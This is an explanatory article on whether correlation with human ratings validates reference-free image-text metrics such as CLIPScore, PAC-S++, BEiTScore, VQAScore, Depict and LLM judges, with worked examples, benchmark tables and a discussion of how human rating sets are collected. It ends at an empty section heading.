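# Can correlation with human rankings validate reference-free image-text scores?

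## What a reference-free image-text score is and what agreement with people can show

A reference-free image-text score is a number that a program computes from an image and a text alone to rate how well they match. Researchers use such scores to evaluate captioning models, which describe images in words, and image generators, which produce images from written descriptions called prompts. Older, reference-based scores compare a caption with references, which are captions that people wrote for the same image. References can be expensive to collect, which makes reference-free scores attractive. A widely used one is CLIPScore, which Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues introduced in *CLIPScore* (2021). Since nobody can look up the true quality of a caption, researchers accept or reject a metric (the procedure that produces the score) mainly by how closely it reproduces people's rankings of captions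 or generated images.

### One photograph, two captions

A photograph shows a dirt biker riding through a wood, and one of its four reference captions is "A dirt biker in the forest." Two other captions are to be scored. The first, "A grey dog walks on top of a fallen tree in the woods," does not fit the picture. The second, "Someone riding an off-road motorcycle between trees," was invented for this example and does fit.

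BLEU-1, about the simplest word-overlap metric, is essentially the share of a caption's words that also occur in the references. Six of the dog caption's thirteen words have a match ("a" twice, "on", "in", "the" and "woods"), so it scores 46.2%. Only two of the motorcycle caption's seven words have a match ("motorcycle" and "trees"), so it scores 28.6%. BLEU-1 therefore ranks the dog caption well above the motorcycle caption, even though the picture shows a motorcyclist and no dog.

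The photograph, its references and the dog caption come from an illustration by Hessel and colleagues, in which people gave the dog caption the lowest rating, 1 out of 4. Its CLIPScore was 37.4. The invented caption has no published score, but the illustration also includes a photograph of a snowboarder with the correct caption "Person snowboarding at a ski slope." People rated that caption 4 out of 4, and its CLIPScore was 74.0. Its BLEU-1 score was only 33.3, because "at" and "a" are the only words it shares with its references. CLIPScore therefore ranks the two published captions in the same order as people did, while BLEU-1 reverses that order. Two hand-picked cases can show that such errors happen, but not how often.

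Other reference-based metrics are more refined. METEOR also counts word stems and synonyms as matches, CIDEr gives common words less weight, and SPICE turns each caption into a graph of objects and relations before comparing. In this illustration, SPICE, METEOR and a variant of CIDEr all make the same mistake as BLEU-1. The problem is the comparison with references, because an image has many good captions and the references include only a few. Berger, Stanovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Surveying the Landscape of Image Captioning Evaluation*, give a picture for which "Lego figures in the middle of the desert" and "A pyramid with statues of ancient kings" are both valid captions, though they share no content words. If one were the reference, the other would score close to zero. Sarto, Cornia and Cucchiara (2025), in *Image Captioning Evaluation in the Age of Multimodal LLMs*, also point out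 that these older metrics don't take the image as an input.

Reference captions can include information that no program can recover from the image's pixels. For example, a person who writes a caption for a news photograph may know who is in it and why the newspaper printed it. A reference-free metric scores captions without this information.

### CLIP and the CLIPScore formula

A program that scores a caption without references must compare the picture with the sentence directly. CLIPScore does this with CLIP, a model that OpenAI researchers described in 2021. CLIP has two encoders, one for images and one for text. Each turns its input into a vector, a list of numbers (512 in the version that CLIPScore uses). Both vectors lie in the same space, so the program can measure the angle between them. The cosine of that angle, called the cosine similarity, is 1 when the vectors point the same way,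 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained the encoders from scratch to match images with texts, using 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. At each step, the training program took a batch of 32,768 pairs and compared every image with every text. It then adjusted both encoders to raise the cosine similarity of the 32,768 true pairs and lower that of the more than one billion mismatched combinations.

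CLIP learned which text accompanies which picture on the web, and nobody rated a caption at any point in the process. Matching text to pictures is a different task from judging caption quality, and Hessel and colleagues called it a surprising empirical finding that CLIP could largely tell good captions from poor ones.

Their formula is short. With **c** for the vector of the candidate caption (the caption to be scored) and **v** for the vector of the image,

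CLIPScore(**c**, **v**) = 2.5 × max(cos(**c**, **v**), 0).

The maximum replaces any negative cosine with zero. This is a precaution, as Hessel and colleagues never observed a negative one. The cosines they did observe ran from roughly 0 to roughly 0.4, and the factor 2.5 stretches that range to roughly 0 to 1. For the snowboarding caption the published 74.0 is 100 times the score, so the cosine must have been 0.296:

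2.5 × max(0.296, 0) = 2.5 × 0.296 = 0.74.

Dividing the dog caption's score by 2.5 gives a cosine of about 0.15. Multiplying every cosine by 2.5 makes the numbers easier to read but doesn't change any ranking.

A captioning model's score is the plain average of the scores of its image-caption pairs. A model that had written both published captions, the right one and the absurd one, would score (74.0 + 37.4) / 2 = 55.7, and a reader couldn't tell from that figure that half its output was wrong.

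Papers use the name "CLIP score" for different formulas. *Fine-tuning Flow Matching Generative Models with Intermediate Feedback* (2025) defines it as 100 times the cosine, without the factor of 2.5. *LogicVal* (2026), a benchmark for image generators, uses the raw cosine from Long-CLIP, a variant of CLIP that handles longer texts. Papers could therefore report the same cosine of 0.3 as 0.3, 30 or 0.75.

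There are other ways to get a reference-free score besides CLIPScore. *Evaluating Text-to-Visual Generation with Image-to-Text Generation* (2024) presents VQAScore, which is the probability that a model answers "yes" when asked whether the figure shows the text. Another method uses a judge, which is a generative vision-language model (one that takes in images and text together) instructed to rate the pair directly.

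### Captions for an image, images for a prompt

Hessel and colleagues built CLIPScore to compare several captions of the same image and find which describes it best. Developers of image generators soon used it in reverse, to find which generated image best matches a given prompt. The formula stays the same because the cosine between two vectors doesn't depend on their order.

This second use is common today. *LogicVal* lists three widely used measures of how well an image fits its prompt: CLIPScore, a vision-language judge, and Soft-TIFA, which breaks the prompt into small questions about the picture. *Best-of-N Guidance for Test-time Diffusion Alignment* (2026) also reports CLIP score as a reference-free estimate of the match between prompt and image, but cautions that it may miss fine errors of composition.

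The formula treats image and text symmetrically, but the people whose judgement it is meant to track judge captions and generated images differently. People rating captions check whether a sentence is true of an ordinary photograph and mentions what matters, while people rating generated images look for errors in the picture, such as an extra cube or the right objects in the wrong places. A metric can be good at catching one kind of mistake and poor at catching the other. *GenEval* (2023), which uses object detectors to check generated images against their prompts, agreed with human judgement much more closely than CLIPScore did on prompts that combine several requirements.

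### The score and the test of the score

A reference-free metric scores an image and a text without using a human reference caption. Researchers test the metric by correlating its scores with human ratings. This is consistent with the term "reference-free" because the ratings are needed only for the test, not to compute the score. Reference-based metrics such as BLEU and CIDEr go through the same test, often on the same ratings.

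To test a metric, researchers ask people to rate a sample of image-text pairs, and the metric scores the same pairs without access to the ratings. The researchers then compare the two lists, usually with a rank correlation, which measures how similarly they order the pairs. It is 1 when the orders are identical, −1 when one is the reverse of the other, and near 0 when they are unrelated.

After a metric has been compared with human ratings, researchers use it on new images, captions and models, with its scores in place of new human ratings. *VIF-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for image generators that work from several input pictures, is a typical case. It compared its vision-language judges with human ratings on a subset of 168 images, found good agreement (on some criteria about as good as between two people), and took this as support for the automatic evaluation as a whole.

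A metric can be reference-free without having been tested for agreement with people. In *A Reconstruction-Based Framework for Caption Evaluation Beyond Reference Captions*, Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) score a caption by giving it to an image generator and checking how well a second model can answer questions about the original photograph from the generated image. The comparison uses no human caption, but they say that agreement with people "requires separate validation".

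Their own results show why one would want it. They scored seven captioning models with five metrics. CLIPScore ranked the smaller of two Qwen3-VL models just ahead of the much larger one, 26.84 to 26.81, while the other four metrics ranked the larger model first. The CLIPScore gap is tiny and may be noise, but even if it were ten times as wide, we couldn't tell from the scores alone which order people would choose.

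Comparing automatic scores with one another doesn't help either. *Can AI Draw Science?* (2026), a benchmark for scientific figures, reports moderate agreement between two automatic judges from different companies on 46 image pairs. But two judges can miss the same errors and so agree on figures that a scientist would reject. The benchmark's developers treat the result as a stopgap while they collect expert ratings, and they do not want anyone to read the scores as calibrated measurements until they have those ratings.

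### What has to carry over

Published work often justifies using a reference-free score with a single clause about its correlation with human judgments. *Fine-tuning Flow Matching Generative Models with Intermediate Feedback* uses CLIP score as its main measure of how well images fit their prompts because it "has been shown to correlate well with human judgments". Lightning AI's *CLIPScore* page, documentation for a software version of the metric, has almost the same wording. Neither passage specifies the images, the kind of text or the raters behind this correlation. Hessel and colleagues tested their metric on captions for photographs, clip art, pictures from Twitter and news images, not on the output of image generators.

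Such a clause relies on the inference that because the metric ordered the items in the sample much as people did, it will order new items much as people would, even when the images, the models and the purpose are new. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do learned image captioning metrics generalize?*, make this point about metrics trained on human ratings, whose correlation on a test set they call "a claim about generalization". The point applies equally to a metric like CLIPScore, which was not trained on human ratings. The correlation is measured only on the sample, so whether it carries over to new items needs to be examined. This matters because only 94 of the 314 captioning papers that Berger and colleagues surveyed included any human evaluation of their own.

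Some direct evidence supports CLIPScore on new images of a familiar kind. Hessel and colleagues gathered 250 personal photographs that had never been on the internet and had two programs caption each one. CLIPScore gave the higher score to the caption most raters preferred in 86% of cases. The photographs were new to CLIP, but they showed animals, streets and landscapes, much like the pictures in the standard test sets, and the captions were plain descriptions.

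New captioning models are harder to score because they write long, detailed descriptions, whereas CLIP's text encoder takes in at most 76 tokens (words or pieces of words). *MONET* (2026), which introduces a large image-text dataset, showed people an image with two captions at a time, across 5,000 images, and ranked the caption sources by their votes. It names three encoders whose cosine similarities agree with that ranking, and the CLIP encoder it also tried is not among them. The usual test samples would probably not have exposed such a problem. *BEiTScore* (2026), which introduces a newer reference-free metric, says that existing human-judgement benchmarks mostly test overall fit with fairly short captions, and considers them insufficient on their own.

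Something similar seems to have happened to *GenEval*. Its developers checked it in 2023 against 6,000 human annotations of 1,200 images, and it agreed with the annotators 91% of the time when they were unanimous. *EPIC* (2026), a method for steering image generators, produced 227 images that the GenEval evaluator marked as failures. GPT-5.5 then judged that 190 of them, or 84%, did satisfy the prompt. GPT-5.5 is not a person, and it checked only the failures, so it could not find images that GenEval had wrongly passed. Still, the evaluator had stayed the same while the images changed, and its agreement with people in 2023 is no longer much of a guide to its accuracy on new images.

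The purpose of a caption can also change, even when the images and models stay the same. Berger and colleagues note that a caption for a blind reader should replace the picture, while a newspaper caption adds to it. Raters for the standard datasets were told to judge whether the text reflects what is in the image and adds nothing that is not there, which suits the first purpose. Agreement with their ratings therefore tests how well a metric judges literal description. Hessel and colleagues also tested CLIPScore on news captions, where it did only slightly better than chance, and they advise against reference-free evaluation for such captions.

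## How the main scores turn an image and a text into a number

CLIPScore is the scaled cosine between an image vector and a text vector. Most newer metrics differ from it in one of four ways. Some keep the cosine and improve the encoders, while others learn from human ratings how to compare the vectors. Question-answering metrics use a vision-language model's answers to questions about the image, and judge metrics use a rating that such a model gives directly.

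### Better encoders for the same cosine

PAC-S++ computes a cosine as CLIPScore does, but with a retrained CLIP. CLIP had learned from alt-texts, the descriptions that web pages attach to their pictures, which read quite differently from captions. *LLM-Free Image Captioning Evaluation in Reference-Flexible Settings* (Hirano, Wada and colleagues, 2025) reports that PAC-S++'s developers therefore trained CLIP further on generated images and captions, without using human ratings.

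Metrics of this kind need very little compute. Hirano and colleagues timed a range of metrics on the test sets of three captioning benchmarks, using a single gaming graphics card, and PAC-S++ took about 47 seconds.

Their main weakness is that the two encoders work separately. The text encoder has no access to the image, so it must fit everything that could matter about the caption into one vector. As *BEiTScore* describes it, the scores therefore tend to treat captions as bags of words, which means they depend much more on which words occur than on their arrangement.

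CLIP also has a length limit, so two captions that differ only after the cut-off get the same score. Long-CLIP raises the limit, and SPECS is a CLIP-based metric designed for long captions. Both still reduce the whole description to a single vector.

### Learning the comparison from human ratings

The cosine of two vectors of length one is the sum of the products of their matching entries. Every product counts equally, although some may predict people's ratings of the caption much better than others. Regression metrics instead take the separate products and combine them with a function fitted to human ratings.

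Polos (2024) scores a candidate text using references as well as the image. It encodes the candidate and a reference with a text-only encoder, and encodes the candidate, the reference and the image with CLIP. Then it multiplies the candidate's vectors, number by number, with those of the reference and the image, and also takes the differences. Zhang and colleagues' reconstruction of these inputs has 6,144 numbers for each reference. A neural network trained on human ratings turns these inputs into one score. DENEB (2024) also relies on fixed products and differences, but its training data has more images and fewer ratings.

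Hirano and colleagues built Pearl (2025) to work with or without references. Three pairs of encoders (CLIP and two newer models, BLIP-2 and BEiT-3) turn the image and the candidate text into vectors, and two small networks compare the vectors in each pair. One network starts as subtraction and the other as multiplication, and training on ratings adjusts both. Further layers combine the results into a score between 0 and 1.

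When there are references, Pearl also scores the candidate against each of them and averages the highest of these scores with the image score. With an image score of 0.6 and reference scores of 0.5 and 0.8, the result is (0.6 + 0.8) / 2 = 0.7. Without references, the result is the image score, 0.6.

Pearl took about two and a half minutes on the timing test. Its score can rise for correct details even when the caption names the wrong subject. One test caption read "the elephant is brown", but the animal it described was not an elephant. People rated the caption 0 on a scale from 0 to 1, while Pearl gave it 0.21. Hirano and colleagues suspect that the correct colour raised the score.

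BEiTScore (2026) is a cross-encoder that needs no references. Pieces of the image and words of the caption enter one network together, rather than being encoded as separate vectors and then compared. Each layer can relate any word to any part of the image, and a small output layer then produces a number between 0 and 1. Every image-text pair therefore needs its own run through the network, whereas CLIPScore can encode an image once and reuse the vector for any number of captions.

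Its developers started from a version of BEiT-3 that could already answer questions about images, and trained it in two stages. First it learned to tell correct captions from spoiled ones. A language model had spoiled many of them by changing objects, numbers or spatial relations, or by swapping who does what to whom, and a program had made others by repeating or shuffling words. In the second stage the developers fitted the model to human ratings from four collections. The two versions have 222 million and 675 million parameters. (The paper's running text says billions, but the millions in its results table are right.)

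A regression metric depends on the ratings its developers fitted it to, including any quirks in those ratings. Zhang and colleagues found that the recent rating collections share many samples, so researchers may also end up testing a metric on its own training data.

### Asking questions about the picture

TIFA (2023) uses questions to check a generated image against its prompt. For the prompt "two red cubes on a table", one question might be "How many cubes are there?", with "two" as the expected answer. DSG (2024) first breaks the prompt into small units such as "cube, red" and turns each into a yes/no question whose expected answer is always "yes". In both methods, a vision-language model answers the questions from the image, and the score depends on how many answers match the expected ones.

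Counting matches produces many ties. *DEPICT* (Ramos, Silva and colleagues, 2026) found that DSG gave between 31% and 41% of images a perfect score, so it could not rank those images against one another. Soft-TIFA avoids this by averaging the model's probabilities of "yes" instead of counting answers. VQAScore also uses the probability of "yes", but it puts the entire prompt into one question. This preserves context that is lost when the prompt is split into several questions, but VQAScore can miss small errors.

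Metrics that always expect "yes" fail when the prompt says that something should be absent. Depict, the metric that Ramos and colleagues propose, has no fixed expected answer. A model writes yes/no questions about the prompt and answers each of them twice, once from the image and once from the prompt alone. The score for a question is the probability that the two answers agree:

agreement = (yes from image × yes from prompt) + (no from image × no from prompt).

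Some questions have no clear answer in the prompt, and these should count for less. Depict therefore gives each question a commitment weight:

weight = | yes from prompt − no from prompt |.

The instructions that Depict gives its model include the prompt "a clown without a balloon". Suppose image A shows a smiling clown with no balloon and image B shows the same clown holding one. The probabilities of "yes" below are invented, and "no" gets the remaining probability.

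| Question | Yes from prompt | Weight | Yes from A | Agreement, A | Yes from B | Agreement, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a clown? | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| Is there a balloon? | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.14 |
| Is the clown smiling? | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.54 | 0.90 | 0.54 |

For the balloon question and image A, the agreement is 0.10 × 0.05 + 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.86. Both answers are almost certainly "no", and that counts as a match. The weighted average over the three questions is

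(0.90 × 0.86 + 0.90 × 0.86 + 0.10 × 0.54) / (0.90 + 0.90 + 0.10) = 0.84

for image A, and 0.50 for image B. Soft-TIFA would average the "yes" probabilities from the image and get 0.63 for A and 0.90 for B, so it would prefer the picture with the balloon.

Depict finally averages this result with a VQAScore-style answer to one question about the whole prompt. If that answer were 0.90 for A and 0.40 for B, the final scores would be 0.87 and 0.45.

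Averaging the two halves helps because they make different mistakes. Ramos and colleagues compared them on GenAI-Bench, a set of 9,600 generated images that people rated from 1 to 5 for how well they fit their prompts. The two halves ordered 19% of the image pairs differently. Of those pairs, the whole-prompt question ordered 53% correctly, the separate questions 47%, and their average 60%. The commitment weight makes little difference in practice, because the prompt leaves very few questions open.

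Because it asks many questions, Depict runs the model about 13 times per image on GenAI-Bench, while VQAScore runs it once. The measured difference in time is smaller, at 0.49 seconds against 0.10 on a data-centre chip, because most of the runs produce only one word. A more basic weakness is that Depict uses the same model to answer from the image and from the prompt. If the model tends to associate clowns with balloons, it may wrongly answer "yes" both times, and Depict will count the shared error as agreement.

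### Asking for a rating

A judge's instructions set the rating scale. In the version Zhang and colleagues used, which follows a judge called FLEUR (2024), the scale runs from 0 for a caption that does not describe the image at all to 9 for one that describes it accurately and clearly. If the program used only the digit the model prints, thousands of captions would share ten possible scores.

FLEUR introduced a way round this, which uses the probabilities behind the printed digit. Before a language model prints anything, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Zhang and colleagues take the probabilities p₀ to p₉ of the ten digits and compute the expected rating, scaled to lie between 0 and 1:

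score = (0 × p₀ + 1 × p₁ + … + 9 × p₉) / (p₀ + p₁ + … + p₉) / 9.

Suppose the model gives the digit 6 a probability of 0.2, 7 a probability of 0.5, 8 a probability of 0.2, and the remaining 0.1 to tokens that are not digits. The expected rating is (1.2 + 3.5 + 1.6) / 0.9 = 7.0, and the score is 0.78. For a second caption, the probabilities of 6, 7 and 8 are 0.1, 0.5 and 0.3. The most likely digit is again 7, but the expected rating is 7.2 and the score is 0.80, so the metric can rank the second caption above the first.

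FLEUR uses a general-purpose model without additional training, while EXPERT (2025) uses one fine-tuned for scoring. EXPERT gives the score first and then a short explanation that covers fluency, relevance and descriptiveness, so the explanation cannot have influenced the score.

Koyama, Matsuda and colleagues (2026), in *RIGEL*, changed how the model produces the rating. A language model's output layer assigns a value to each of about 100,000 tokens, but a rating on their scale needs only five. They trained a new output layer with five outputs to imitate the model's own probabilities for the digits 1 to 5, then froze that layer and adjusted the rest of the model to match human ratings. The score is again the expected rating, scaled to run from 0 to 1.

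Judges are the slowest metrics. FLEUR took 3.7 hours on the test that PAC-S++ finished in 47 seconds, and G-VEval, which sends each caption to OpenAI's GPT-4o, took 11 hours. Computing an expected rating also requires the probabilities of all the digits, and Zhang and colleagues note that companies reveal only some of these for their hosted models. Rigel needs access to the model's internals, so it cannot use hosted models.

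Judges also miss errors that a person would notice. One caption in Koyama and colleagues' tests gave the word "crepes" on a sign as "cremes" and left out the background. People gave it 0.42 on average, while Rigel gave it 0.78 and both FLEUR and G-VEval gave it 0.83. Hirano and colleagues also raise the concern that language models tend to favour text they wrote themselves, which could distort a comparison if the judge is related to one of the captioning models.

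### Agreement with people on captions

The table below gives the agreement with human ratings that *BEiTScore* reports for reference-free metrics on two older caption sets, Flickr8k-Expert and Composite. Agreement is in points of Kendall's tau, a rank correlation based on how many pairs of captions the metric orders as people do. The paper also covers newer test sets, but Zhang and colleagues found parts of two of them in the training data for BEiTScore and EXPERT. The cost column gives billions of arithmetic operations.

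| Metric | Parameters (millions) | Cost | Flickr8k-Expert | Composite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore, small encoder | 151 | 7 | 52.3 | 51.8 |
| CLIPScore, large encoder | 428 | 84 | 54.7 | 55.4 |
| Long-CLIP, large encoder | 428 | 99 | 53.9 | 50.5 |
| SPECS | 151 | 9 | 30.4 | 24.1 |
| PAC-S++, small encoder | 155 | 5 | 54.5 | 55.7 |
| PAC-S++, large encoder | 431 | 56 | 57.4 | 59.4 |
| BEiTScore, small | 222 | 84 | 59.4 | 58.9 |
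| BEiTScore, large | 675 | 297 | 60.2 | 59.5 |
| VQAScore | 11,460 | 3,742 | 41.0 | 53.4 |
| FLEUR | 13,351 | 9,317 | 53.0 | 60.8 |
| EXPERT | 13,351 | 9,317 | 56.7 | 61.8 |

The large BEiTScore model leads on Flickr8k-Expert. EXPERT leads on Composite but uses about thirty times as much compute. Long-CLIP and SPECS accept longer texts, but that doesn't help here because the captions are short.

The most surprising result is VQAScore's, which falls more than ten points below even the small CLIPScore on Flickr8k-Expert. But when the same researchers tested the metrics on the generated images of GenAI-Bench, VQAScore came first with a Spearman correlation (another rank correlation) of 0.499, while the large CLIPScore reached 0.156. Someone who validated the two metrics only on captions would have picked the wrong one for judging image generators.

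Koyama and colleagues report reference-free scores for Pearl and Rigel, which are missing from this table. Pearl reaches 56.6 on Flickr8k-Expert and 58.4 on Composite, and Rigel reaches 59.9 and 64.3. Adding these figures to the table would be a mistake, because the two papers report different scores for the metrics they share. On Composite, Koyama and colleagues list FLEUR at 63.5 and EXPERT at 65.0, while the table lists them at 60.8 and 61.8. In Koyama and colleagues' results, Rigel scores higher than EXPERT on Flickr8k-Expert and slightly lower on Composite.

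Adding references doesn't always help. Pearl gains two points on both sets, but Rigel gains 1.8 on Composite and loses 0.9 on Flickr8k-Expert.

### How much of the gain comes from the underlying model

A metric consists of a scoring rule and a model that the rule uses, and newer metrics usually change both. In the table, the larger encoder alone adds 2.4 points for CLIPScore on Flickr8k-Expert and 3.6 on Composite. The retraining behind PAC-S++ adds about as much with the small encoder.

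Much of the learned metrics' performance also comes from their encoders. In their 2026 re-ranking of 33 metrics, Zhang and colleagues replaced the neural network in Polos with ridge regression, which is little more than a weighted sum of the inputs. On the three most recent test sets, they could not distinguish this version's performance from the original's. Replacing CLIP with SigLIP, a newer encoder, then added 1.2 to 1.9 points.

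Hirano and colleagues ran a similar ablation on the version of Pearl that uses references. Replacing its trainable comparison with fixed products and differences lowered its results by 1.9 points on Flickr8k-Expert and 0.9 on Composite, whereas removing CLIP lowered them by 4.4 and 4.9.

Training on human ratings made the biggest difference for Rigel. With the new output layer, this training raised its agreement on Flickr8k-Expert from 22.6 to 59.9 points. A version with the same training but the original output layer reached 59.4. All of Rigel's results come from single runs, so the half-point difference could easily be chance.

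The clearest comparison comes from Ramos and colleagues, who ran several question-answering metrics on the same models. These are Spearman correlations with the human ratings in GenAI-Bench:

| Metric | Underlying model | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore | CLIP | 0.168 |
| VQAScore | CLIP-FlanT5, its original 2024 model | 0.553 |
| VQAScore | Qwen3-VL-4B | 0.628 |
| Depict | Qwen3-VL-4B | 0.630 |
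| Soft-TIFA | Qwen3.5-27B | 0.546 |
| DSG | Qwen3.5-27B | 0.549 |
| VQAScore | Qwen3.5-27B | 0.698 |
| Depict | Qwen3.5-27B | 0.720 |

VQAScore differs from CLIPScore in both its rule and its model, so these figures don't show how much of the gain in correlation came from each. From the original VQAScore to the best Depict result, the correlation rises by 0.167. Giving VQAScore the newer model, with its rule unchanged, accounts for 0.145 of this, and Depict's rule adds the other 0.022. On the smaller Qwen3-VL-4B, Depict's rule adds only 0.002.

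The rule also matters, because a bad one can cancel the benefit of a good model. Soft-TIFA and DSG, running on the 27-billion-parameter model, do slightly worse than VQAScore did with its 2024 model. When Ramos and colleagues kept Soft-TIFA's questions but changed the scoring from always expecting "yes" to weighted agreement, the correlation rose from 0.546 to 0.671. The same change raised accuracy on a test full of negated captions from 19% to 88%. Among the better rules, however, the choice of model matters more.

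A bigger or newer model does not necessarily improve VQAScore. Its correlation with human rankings is 0.695 with the 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5 and practically the same with the 27-billion version. It drops to 0.659 with Qwen3.8-27B, a later release. Across the eleven models in the main comparison, the correlation ranges from 0.462 to 0.723 on the same images and with the same question.

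A claim that VQAScore correlates well with human judgement is therefore incomplete unless it names the model. Even then, the correlation may differ between papers. Ramos and colleagues measured 0.553 on GenAI-Bench with CLIP-FlanT5, while *BEiTScore* measured 0.499 with a model of the same name. That gap is more than twice the improvement from Depict's rule.

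## Collecting the human judgements

A metric's correlation with human ratings varies from paper to paper partly because both the model inside the metric and the ratings themselves differ. Researchers who collect ratings have to choose images and texts, decide what to ask about them, recruit enough people, and choose an answer format. Each of these choices can change which metric looks best, and sometimes which image generator does.

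### Images and texts

Most tests of caption metrics use one or more of seven sets of human judgements. The oldest two, Flickr8k-Expert and Flickr8k-CF, use everyday photographs. People wrote all the captions in both, as Wada, Kaneda and colleagues (2024) note in *Polos*, so neither tests how well a metric handles captioning models' mistakes. Composite has three captions for each photograph, one of them a reference. Pascal-50S has four equal groups of caption pairs: two correct human captions, a correct and an incorrect human caption, a human and a machine caption, and two machine captions.

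Wada and colleagues built a much larger set, Polaris, with captions from ten captioning models, including some old ones so that the quality would vary. Matsuda, Wada and Sugiura (2024), in *DENEB*, objected that Polaris had only about one image for every ten samples, and extended it into Nebula, which has about three times as many different images. Spica, the set used for the Pearl metric, is larger still.

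Hirano and colleagues measured how varied each dataset's photographs are by turning them into CLIP vectors and comparing the region they span with that of OpenImages, a very large photo collection. The Flickr8k sets cover 25% of the OpenImages region, Composite 50%, Nebula 85% and Spica 92%. A high correlation on Flickr8k-Expert therefore comes from a narrow range of photographs.

Three common sets for image generators are TIFA160, GenAI-Bench and RichHF-18K.

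| Set | Images and texts | What people gave |
|---|---|---|
| Flickr8k-Expert | 5,664 image-caption pairs, 1,000 photographs | Three ratings a pair, from 1 (unrelated to the image) to 4 (no errors) |
| Flickr8k-CF | 47,830 image-caption pairs, 1,000 photographs | At least three yes/no answers a pair; the score is the share of "yes" |
| Composite | 11,962 image-caption pairs, 3,964 photographs | One graded rating a pair |
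| Pascal-50S | 4,000 pairs of captions | 48 choices a pair, made from a reference caption without the image |
| Polaris | Captions for 13,691 photographs | 131,020 ratings on a five-point scale, from 550 people |
| Nebula | 32,978 photographs with one caption each | About four ratings a caption on a five-point scale, from 805 people |
| Spica | Captions for 75,535 photographs | 333,397 ratings on a five-point scale, from 2,360 people |
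| TIFA160 | Images generated from 160 prompts | Two ratings an image on a five-point scale |
| GenAI-Bench | 9,600 generated images | Ratings from 1 to 5 |
| RichHF-18K | About 18,000 generated images | Marks on faulty regions and mismatched words, plus ratings |

### What people judge

The top rating in Flickr8k-Expert means that a caption describes the image without errors. Raters for Polaris and Spica instead weighed fluency, relevance and descriptiveness in a single number. A caption that is true but leaves things out can therefore rate well in Flickr8k-Expert and badly in the other two. One caption in Polaris reads "a brown teddy bear sitting in a cardboard box". Human raters gave it only 0.50 on a scale from 0 to 1, probably because the box also held other things, while the Polos metric gave it 0.79.

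What raters can see matters too. In Pascal-50S, they chose between two captions after reading a reference, without seeing the image. Hessel and colleagues report that when both captions were correct and human-written, CLIPScore agreed with the majority in 56.5% of cases and CIDEr in 65.1%. Part of that gap may come from the set-up, since CIDEr used references, as the raters did, while CLIPScore used the image. The raters for Spica saw both the image and its references, so they too had information that a reference-free metric lacks.

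*Transparent Human Evaluation for Image Captioning* (Kasai, Sakaguchi and colleagues, 2021) splits the single rating in two. Its protocol, THumB, scores each caption from 1 to 5 for accuracy (whether the description is true) and again for coverage (whether it includes what matters in the picture). The total is the average of the two scores, minus small penalties for faults such as bad grammar.

One of their photographs shows a dish of broccoli and pasta. The caption "A close up of a plate of broccoli" gets 5 for accuracy and 3 for coverage, because it leaves out the pasta. "A plate of pasta and broccoli on a table" gets 4 for each, because no table is visible. Both captions have an overall score of 4, though one is incomplete and the other is partly false.

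Kasai and colleagues scored 2,500 captions in this way, five for each of 500 photographs. Four of the five came from captioning models and one from a person. They then computed Pearson correlations, which measure how close two lists of numbers come to a straight-line relation. CLIPScore's correlation was 0.32 with the total, 0.28 with coverage and only 0.17 with accuracy. CIDEr correlated more with accuracy (0.21) than with coverage (0.11). The correlation with accuracy is the relevant one for judging how well a metric detects false statements, and it can't be calculated from a set with only one overall rating per caption.

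The split also showed that the best model's captions fell short of the human captions most in coverage. Their average totals were 4.25 and 4.56. CLIPScore gave the two sets nearly the same score (0.784 and 0.791), and the metrics that use only references ranked the human captions last or second to last.

Some later work separates the questions further. Annotators for *VCap* (2026) check single statements against the image and the captions. They then rank five captions of the image separately for accuracy, completeness and fineness of detail.

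### How many people, and how well they agree

Three ratings per pair is typical. Wada and colleagues report an average of eight evaluators per caption for Polaris, but Zhang and colleagues count 3.0 ratings per pair in the released data, where about two-thirds of the pairs have only one. Composite has one rating for every pair, so nobody can measure how well its raters agree, as *SPICE* (2016) points out.

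When several people rate the same items, researchers often report Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 minus the ratio of the raters' actual disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means only as much agreement as chance would produce. Spica's alpha is 0.44, even after Hirano and colleagues removed people who answered implausibly fast or kept giving the same rating.

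Agreement depends on who the raters are. *CROC* (2025), a benchmark that tests metrics on matching and deliberately mismatched image-text pairs, had crowd workers judge 2,000 pairs in 26 batches. Despite attention checks, their alpha ranged from −0.05 to 0.656 across batches, with a median of 0.404. Three in-house annotators reached 0.604 on a smaller sample. They were also more accurate than every metric in every category, whereas the crowd workers were less accurate than VQAScore on the items that compared images.

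THumB has some of the highest agreement in this literature, with a kappa of 0.86 for accuracy and 0.82 for coverage. Kappa, like alpha, corrects for chance. But the raters were four of the paper's authors, and the second rater checked and corrected the first one's scores instead of scoring from scratch. Independent raters would probably have agreed less.

Some texts are harder to judge than others. For *NegT2IBench* (2026), a test of image generators on prompts with negation, 36 people judged whether each of 600 images satisfied each element of its prompt. An image's three annotators all agreed on 88.3% of the affirmative statements but only 70.2% of the negated ones, and kappa fell from 0.73 to 0.60. In *Where Does Composition Break?* (2026), three annotators picked the caption that best described an image. Their alpha was 0.86 when the captions were broken into simple parts and 0.77 when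 they were whole. Human judgements are therefore noisier on a set full of complicated texts, and any metric's low correlation with them is partly due to disagreement among the raters.

One way researchers deal with this noise is to collect more ratings where people disagree. *EvalMuse-40K* (2024) started with three annotators per image and collected new ratings whenever their scores differed by two points or more on a five-point scale. The final score is the average of three to six people's ratings. The extra ratings make the average steadier, but averaging can hide that a prompt has more than one reasonable reading.

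Another approach is to measure how well a person would do in the metric's place and use that result as the benchmark. For Nebula, Hirano and colleagues asked four people to rate 330 samples without seeing the reference captions. The four people's ratings had an average Kendall's tau of 63.0 points with the existing scores, compared with 53.0 for Pearl on the full test set. Metrics on this set should therefore not be judged against a score of 100, though Pearl could still improve by ten points.

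A human reference is easy to misread when the held-out person is one of the original raters. *NegT2IBench* compares each annotator with the majority of the other two, but compares each metric with the majority of all three, which is more stable. A metric can score higher than the human reference for that reason alone, and the paper warns against calling such a metric more reliable than a person. The Nebula comparison avoids this problem because it compares the four new raters with the same scores as the metrics.

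### Four ways to ask about the same image

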